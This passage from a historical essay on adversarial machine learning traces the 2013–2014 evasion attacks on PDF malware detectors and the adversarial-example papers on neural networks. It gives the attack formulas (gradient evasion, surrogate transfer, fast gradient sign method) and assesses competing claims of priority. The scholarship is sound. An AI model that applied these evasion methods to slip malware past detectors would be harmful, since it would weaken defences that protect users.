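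The small gap between the last two rows is the most striking result. Full knowledge improved the attack by only about five points over a gradient attack on a surrogate that used a different type of classifier and different training data. The surrogate was also a poor copy of PDFrate. When Šrndić and Laskov tested it on PDFrate's training data, it was right only 61% of the time, and it classified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as benign before the attack began. Changes computed on it still lowered PDFrate's scores. An attack transfers when it is built on one model and succeeds against another. These results are much stronger evidence for transfer than the 2013 test, which used matching classifiers.

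They also tested a defence that PDFrate's developers had proposed, which was to train the detector on simulated attacks. It worked if the simulation matched the real attack. Otherwise accuracy on the attack files fell below 10%.

PDFrate was an easier target than a commercial product would have been, because its features were well documented and its operators did not retrain the model under attack. Šrndić and Laskov admitted that a defender who knew what to look for could easily spot their changes. They called their attack the first automated practical attack on a deployed learning-based classifier that required no knowledge of the trained model and produced real files. The word "automated" matters because, as they acknowledged, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto had already evaded PDFrate in a small experiment.

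### How "Wild Patterns" tells the story

In their 2018 history, Biggio and Roli present the three papers as a mistaken hypothesis followed by its refutation. They recall reading the February 2013 paper and wondering what would happen if someone designed an attack specifically for nonlinear classifiers. Using the gradient was the obvious approach, and they had already treated the evasion of linear classifiers as an optimisation problem. They write that Šrndić and Laskov then used the new attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. Biggio and Roli conclude that the hypothesis about nonlinear classifiers was wrong, because surviving an attack suited to linear classifiers is no evidence that a classifier would survive a stronger one.

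The verdict is fair on general security. In the 2014 study, the gradient attack moved all 100 files well into the benign region of the surrogate, an RBF SVM. But the comparison in the February paper partly held up, since the RBF SVM was still harder to evade than the linear one in tests later that year.

This story also simplifies the papers, since neither of the later two attacked the February detector. One attacked a detector that used keyword counts, and the other attacked a random forest with different features. The 2014 paper doesn't cite the February one, so it contains no explicit retraction. The first direct test seems to have come in 2016, when, according to Maiorca and colleagues, other researchers evaded both PDFrate and Hidost, a system that Šrndić describes in his thesis as a generalisation of the February detector's features. These researchers used a genetic algorithm, a form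 of trial and error that keeps the most successful variants. They could delete content as well as add it, whereas Šrndić and Laskov's attacker could not delete anything.

Biggio and Roli also say that the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear learning algorithms. However, the paper states that the digit attack targeted an SVM with a linear kernel. Biggio's 2022 lecture slides, *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples*, show the same 3 and 7 under the label "Nonlinear SVM (RBF kernel)". The paper's description may be wrong, but without a published correction it is the better evidence, so the claim to have attacked nonlinear classifiers has to rest on the PDF experiments.

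The 2013 paper's claim that earlier work on evasion dealt only with linear and convex-inducing classifiers is also too strong. Šrndić and Laskov had evaded a decision tree in February, and a decision tree can draw boundaries that are neither linear nor convex. In 2012, PDFrate's developers, Charles Smutz and Angelos Stavrou, had simulated an attack on their own random forest by giving malicious files typical benign values for its six most important features. Maiorca and colleagues report that this reduced its accuracy by more than 20%, but they still credit the 2013 gradient attack with showing "for the first time" that nonlinear malware detectors can be vulnerable.

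In February, Šrndić and Laskov noted that an attacker could collect similar data and train a surrogate classifier to approximate theirs. Biggio and Roli say that they and their co-authors first discussed this idea, which underlies limited-knowledge evasion, in the later gradient paper. Šrndić and Laskov didn't test the idea, so the gradient paper may still contain the first experiment.

The best-supported claim concerns the 2013 attack's method, which works on any classifier whose score has a usable gradient, including kernel SVMs and neural networks. Biggio and Roli's timeline lists no earlier gradient-based evasion of such nonlinear models.

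## Whether the 2013 attack anticipated adversarial examples in deep networks

The neural networks that Biggio, Laskov and their co-authors evaded in 2013 were small, with one hidden layer and about 100 inputs. Their paper appeared at a conference that September. In December, seven researchers, mostly from Google and New York University, posted a paper online in which they fooled far larger networks by changing photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. Many histories of adversarial machine learning begin with the December paper.

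### Changes too small to see

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks learn. A deep network passes its input through many layers of simple units. Their first result was about interpreting these networks. Researchers had been doing this by finding the images that most strongly activate a single unit, and Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units gave equally coherent sets of images. They also looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network change its answer. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected the background or the shape of the object to change, and were surprised that almost nothing visibly did.

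Take an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong class $l$. They looked for the change $r$ that solves

$$\min_r \; \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

where $f$ gives the network's answer, $m$ is the number of pixel values and $\lVert r\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length of the change. This is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a sum instead:

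$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x + r,\, l)$$

The loss is high when the network assigns class $l$ a low probability, and $c$ sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. They searched for a value of $c$ that kept the change small while still producing the wrong answer. They ran each minimisation with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses the gradient and an estimate of the function's curvature. Biggio and colleagues had listed L-BFGS as a possible way to solve their own problem, but chose plain gradient descent.

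The method worked for every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. They attacked networks including AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. For AlexNet, the typical change per pixel (the root mean square) was 0.0065, or less than two of 255 brightness levels. On handwritten digits, a change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. Random noise more than 15 times as large made the digits hard to read but left about half of them correctly classified.

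Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether attacks built for one network transferred to another trained on a separate half of the digit data. The smallest changes that worked against the first network raised the second network's error only to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they scaled the same changes up to 0.1 per pixel, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

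"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggests that adversarial examples are extremely rare but close to almost every image, just as there are rational numbers close to every real number. It also calculates an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change. The limits for the eight main layers multiply to about 790,000, so a small change could grow enormously as it passes through the network, although a high limit does not prove that it does.

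### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave almost the opposite explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers, in which many changes that are individually too small to notice can add up. If a linear score has $n$ features whose weights have average magnitude $m$, an attacker who shifts every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the score raises it by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, that is about 0.8 for a 784-pixel digit and 150 for a photograph with 150,000 pixel values.

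This gave them a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is the change to the image, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $y$ is the correct class and $J$ is the loss that training is meant to reduce. The attacker computes one gradient and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, one network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. For photographs, $\epsilon = 0.007$ was enough to change GoogLeNet's answer, and GoogLeNet was a leading network of the time.

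In their simplest demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s, raising its error from 1.6% to 99%. They do not cite Biggio and colleagues, who had already used the same two digits and a linear classifier to illustrate their own attack.

The linear view also offers an explanation for transfer, which is that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so changing an input in the same direction harms them all. A deep network and a simple linear classifier chose the same wrong class for 84.6% of the altered digits that both misclassified. The deep network and an RBF network, which responds only to inputs near certain points, did so for 54.3% of the digits that both misclassified.

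Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks resistant because the networks' confidence fell to 1.2% on average when they were fooled. This may help explain why Šrndić and Laskov's RBF classifier had withstood mimicry. But Goodfellow and colleagues used a single gradient step, which is a weak test of such a classifier, and the 2013 attack had already evaded RBF SVMs by taking many steps.

Later evidence counts against the linear explanation in its original form. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, and if the explanation were right, an image and its altered version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces and that the network is significantly less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The fast gradient sign method still works, so its success does not show that the explanation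 is right.

### The smallest change or the most confident error

Szegedy and colleagues used a minimum-distance attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Biggio and colleagues used a maximum-confidence attack, which causes the most confident error it can within a fixed budget. A linear classifier with two features shows the difference:

$$g(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - 3$$

A positive score means "malicious". The attacker's input, $(2, 1)$, scores 2. The gradient is $(2, 1)$, with length $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so the shortest way to the boundary is to move opposite the gradient for a distance of $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$. The minimum-distance attack reaches $(1.2, 0.6)$, where the score is zero, and then takes a tiny step to cross the boundary. With a budget of 1.5, the maximum-confidence attack continues in the same direction to about $(0.66, 0.33)$ and a score of −1.35.

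If the defender becomes more cautious and flags everything that scores above −0.5, he catches the first input and misses the second. The same happens if the attacker has worked on a surrogate whose scores are 0.5 too low. This is probably why the attacks of Szegedy and colleagues transferred so much better once they had enlarged the perturbations. Their figures thus support the argument Biggio and colleagues had made a few months earlier for going past the boundary.

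The fast gradient sign method also moves the input as far as a fixed limit allows. If the limit is 0.7 per feature, the attacker moves to $(1.3, 0.3)$, which scores −0.1. The method came out of the deep-learning work, but its objective is closer to that of the 2013 evasion attack than to that of Szegedy and colleagues. Projected gradient descent is essentially the method of the 2013 attack. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with popularising it as a stronger test of networks, and Biggio and Roli write that deep-learning researchers rediscovered it independently.

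Biggio and Roli also consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should involve the smallest possible change. They argue that minimal changes measure how sensitive a model is, while a security test should show how much damage an attacker can do with a given budget. They point out that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used high-confidence attacks to break several defences against minimal changes. Biggio and Roli are defending their own method, but they are right about security. Szegedy and colleagues were asking a different question, and their discovery was how small the change could be. Slides from a course at Northeastern University sensibly present the two attacks as variants of one optimisation problem.

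### What the earlier paper had and what it lacked

| | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues | Goodfellow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appeared | September 2013 | December 2013 (conference 2014) | December 2014 (conference 2015) |
| Purpose | Test security | Understand networks | Explain the errors and train against them |
| Objective | Most confident error within a budget | Smallest change that gives a chosen wrong class | Greatest increase in loss within a budget |
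| Nonlinear targets | RBF SVMs, networks with one hidden layer | Small and very large networks | Deep and RBF networks |
| Suggested cause | Regions with little training data | Rare pockets near every image | Linear behaviour in many dimensions |

The September paper shared more with its successors than its subject would suggest. Biggio and colleagues described "blind spots", regions with little data that a classifier wrongly treats as legitimate, and Szegedy and colleagues used the same phrase as a section heading. Biggio and colleagues proposed adding attack samples to the training data, an idea that goes back to the spam-filter work of 2004. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on digits, and Goodfellow and colleagues made it fast enough to use widely, cutting one network's error on their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Both of the 2013 methods also drew partly on efforts to explain classifiers.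 Golland's work on interpreting kernel classifiers inspired Biggio and colleagues, and Szegedy and colleagues developed theirs while trying to interpret deep networks.

The papers differ less clearly in how visible their changes were than many summaries imply. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked digits, they moved each of 784 pixels by about 64 brightness levels, or some 50,000 levels in all. Biggio and colleagues had allowed 5,000. Spread over a whole image, the larger total leaves the digit readable, but the change is still visible. The striking result was that invisible changes worked on photographs, and the 2013 evasion paper had no comparable result. Its realistic experiments altered keyword counts in PDF files, where an attacker has to keep the exploit working and does not care whether a person can see the change.

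The two sides disagree about who first observed transfer. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, credits Szegedy and colleagues, while Biggio and Roli claim the first experiment for their own group. The surrogate test of September 2013 came first, but it showed transfer only between classifiers of the same type. Szegedy and colleagues showed it between networks of different designs, and between linear classifiers and networks. Biggio and Roli allow for this by limiting their claim to "training the same algorithm on different data".

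The September paper anticipated much of the method, but not the finding that made the subject famous, that a network which recognises photographs very well can fail when they are changed in ways people cannot see. Goodfellow suggests that this finding attracted so much more attention because, until about 2013, mistakes were normal in machine learning and most researchers had no reason to find a few more of them interesting.

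### Whether either group knew of the other's work

There is no sign that Szegedy and colleagues drew on the evasion paper. They cite 13 works, none about attacks. In his 2018 notes, Goodfellow, a co-author of their December paper, calls the two discoveries "concurrent work" and acknowledges that Biggio's group published first. He says his earliest written record of Szegedy's work is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio.

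He does not say what the e-mail contained, and he is not a neutral witness. But if it described the effect, Szegedy had found it before the evasion paper was published, and perhaps before anyone had thought of the 2013 attack. Biggio and Roli say the idea for that attack came from the detector paper of February 2013. Laskov co-wrote both papers and must have known the detector results before they were published, so the idea may have arisen earlier. The order of discovery therefore remains uncertain, although the order of publication is known.

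### How later accounts divide the credit

*Wild Patterns* is largely an argument about this history. Biggio and Roli call the belief that the field began in 2014 the "primary misconception", and cite 11 papers that imply this date. Their timeline links related findings in security and deep learning. One of their examples is distillation, a defence that hides a network's gradients. Other researchers defeated it by attacking a smoother surrogate model, and Biggio and Roli trace this idea to the 2013 evasion paper.

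They are judging their own work, but they claim less than they might have on the main question. They call the two groups' discoveries parallel and give first place to Dalvi and colleagues. Biggio's laboratory later used stronger wording. In keynote slides, it stated that Szegedy, Goodfellow and others "independently re-discovered" adversarial examples in 2014 (sAIferLab, 2025). Using 2014, the year of the conference, makes a three-month gap look longer. On his website, Biggio writes that his team was the first to formalise attacks on machine learning as optimisation problems. This is too strong, because Nelson and colleagues had done so for a spam filter in 2008, and Laskov and Kloft had proposed a general framework in 2009.

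The University of Liechtenstein's claim that the 2013 attack was the first on a trained model overlooks the spam-filter work. The university also dates the deep-learning paper to 2014. It credits the 2013 attack to "the same authors" as the 2012 poisoning paper, but five of the eight people who wrote the 2013 paper did not work on the earlier one.

Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, summarizes the history in four lines on a lecture slide. Dalvi and colleagues fooled a spam filter in 2004, Biggio fooled neural networks in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues fooled ImageNet classifiers "imperceptibly" the same year, and Goodfellow and colleagues found an attack that needs little computation in 2014. The summary is about as fair as four lines allow, even though Goodfellow has a stake in the deep-network researchers' claim to priority.

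The US National Institute of Standards and Technology takes a similar view in its official taxonomy of attacks. NIST (2025) says the two groups "independently discovered" the gradient method in 2013, after the spam-filter work. It lists a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li as an early case of evasion, although that paper is about corrupted training data. NIST also says both 2013 methods require full access to the model, which overlooks the surrogate tests. It describes later attacks that make smaller changes as improvements on both methods, but the evasion attack was not meant to make the smallest change.

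Teaching material is less consistent. Severi and Oprea (2021) treat the two papers as a simultaneous discovery in their notes for a Northeastern course, *CY 7790, Lecture 5*. The online notes *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* credit Szegedy and colleagues alone with first identifying the vulnerability of neural networks, but the September paper contradicts this. IEEE's topic page *Adversarial Machine Learning* credits Szegedy and colleagues with showing that *imperceptible* changes can fool a network, which is defensible. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) goes further, describing the first adversarial attack as the study of an interesting property of neural networks and omitting the security research altogether. *Evasion Attacks*, from October 2026, says more cautiously that the modern literature is "commonly traced" to the discovery of small perturbations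 that fool networks.

Part of the disagreement is about what "adversarial examples" means. Goodfellow says that he coined the term while helping to write the December paper, where it meant images with imperceptible changes. He now prefers a broader definition, which covers any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The keyword counts in the September 2013 evasion paper meet only the broader definition, which the spam messages of 2004 also meet. The evasion paper therefore did not contain the first adversarial examples in either sense, though its gradient attack on neural networks was published before the one in the December paper.

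Readers are unlikely to find Laskov's name in whichever version they read. NIST writes "Biggio et al.", and Goodfellow's slide has only "Biggio". This is ordinary citation practice, and it leaves out other coauthors too. Laskov was the sixth of eight authors on the evasion paper, and Goodfellow was the sixth of seven on the December paper. Goodfellow became the better known of the two in this field partly because he was first author of the 2014 follow-up, whereas Šrndić, not Laskov, was first author of the follow-up attack on PDFrate. The sAIferLab timeline names Laskov for the PDF detector of February 2013 but not for the attack.
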